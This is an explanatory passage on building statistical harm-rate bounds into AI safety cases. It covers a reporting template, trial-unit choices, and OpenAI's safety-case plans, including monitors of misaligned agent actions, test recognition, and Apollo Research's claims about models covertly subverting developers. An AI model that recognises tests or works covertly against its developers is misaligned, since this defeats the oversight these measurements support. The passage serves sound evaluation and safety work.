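Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 fields, which a developer would complete for each model and each category of harm before including a clean result in a safety case. Most of the fields are for numbers the developer already has. The shorter list below adapts the template to a combined bound and adds questions about the judge and the dominant group.

| Item | What to ask | Answer for the refund bot |
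|---|---|---|
| Target | Which harm, in which version of the system, and is it a rate or a maximum? | Rate of wrongful refunds per conversation, refund tool on |
| Unit | What counts as one independent trial? | One conversation |
| Judge | What share of known harms does it catch? | Not measured; the bound assumes all of them |
| Distribution | Where did the tests come from, and why should real use resemble them? | Random draws from the previous bot's logs |
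| Assumption | What would make each group's bound false, and do any groups share it? | New methods of attack; both tested groups share the judge |
| Confidence level | Who divided the chance of error, and when? | The evaluator, before testing: 2.5% for each tested group |
| Dominant group | Which group supplies most of the total, and which would add most if its assumption failed? | Untested use supplies 87%; ordinary use would add most |

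The choice of unit can change the result considerably. Huang's 456 runs were four attempts at each of 114 tasks, and the agent never broke a rule against making more than one call per message. If all the runs were independent, the upper bound on the rate of violations would be 0.66%. If each task counts as one trial, it is 2.6%. For the refund bot, suppose the 3,000 hostile conversations came from only 100 people, and each person's attempts all succeed or fail together. The hostile bound then rises to 3.6%, and the total nearly doubles, to 0.0022.

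In the last field of Kaur's template, the developer should state whether the harm may be too rare for any feasible benchmark to certify and, if so, name the other evidence it relies on.

### What a safety case can use

A safety case argues that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context", as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) put it in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Judging whether 0.00116 is acceptably low requires a threshold. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) discusses a safety case, adapted from a Google DeepMind argument, for a company called RobotCorp. RobotCorp replaced the original's undefined "severe harm" with a quantified threshold for unacceptable harm.

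Sound bounds can be included in the sum without using any of the permitted 5% chance of error, although the safety case must still defend their assumptions. A statistical bound has both assumptions and its own chance of error.

If any term in the sum is a forecast, the total is a forecast too. Suppose an expert predicts that the untested group has a harm rate of 1%. Replacing the trivial bound with that prediction lowers the total from 0.00116 to 0.00017, a reduction of about 85% that rests on one person's opinion. The safety case could report both figures, labelling the first a bound and the second a forecast. Forecasts are also useful for deciding where to test next, and Angell and colleagues suggest that their estimates of rare harmful outputs could guide deployment decisions.

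*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes upper confidence bounds on harm rates among its statistical arguments, and notes that such arguments are sensitive to assumptions of independence and stable conditions. Its own example, however, compares only an estimate with the threshold. It treats a system with an estimated risk score of 0.18 as acceptable because the organisation's threshold is 0.25. If that score were a harm rate from 9 harmful outputs in 50 tests, the 95% upper bound would be about 0.29, and the system would fail because the bound exceeds the threshold.

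Evidence that doesn't concern a rate is harder to include. Kaur leaves open how to combine test results with findings about a model's internal workings, or with trials of how much a model helps people do harm. One idea is that no safety case should claim more confidence than all its evidence together could justify, but Kaur isn't sure this would work for real safety cases, which mix numbers with qualitative arguments.

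### Whether OpenAI's safety cases require a number

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

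According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model. Under them, developers should track whether models recognise tests, set blocking thresholds and monitor agents with high recall, meaning the monitor should catch most misaligned actions. The outline by thezvi also lists worst-case stress tests and "residual risk completeness". Neither account mentions an upper bound on a harm rate or expected harm. A blocking threshold limits a measurement such as test recognition, and somebody still has to connect that measurement to harm.

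OpenAI's later documents follow the same pattern. In November 2026, OpenAI described a safety review at each stage of development that judges whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. Later that month, it proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model. One proposed measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. It measures capability and does not bound harm. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework for its legal duties under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice, which keeps the Preparedness Framework as its foundation.

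Outside assessors may produce some of the missing numbers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes agreements with four organisations whose work is meant to complement the safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims about subversion (covert work against the developer's intentions): that training didn't encourage it, that strong tests don't elicit it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it.

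None of the four claims contains a number, but the last two could be used to derive one. Suppose a monitor flags no attempt in 100,000 independent internal runs, and a separate test shows that it catches at least 80% of attempts. If we allow a 2.5% chance of error for each statement, the rate of attempted subversion is at most about 0.005%, at 95% confidence. This bound would apply to internal use of those models on similar tasks, and customers' use would need a separate row.
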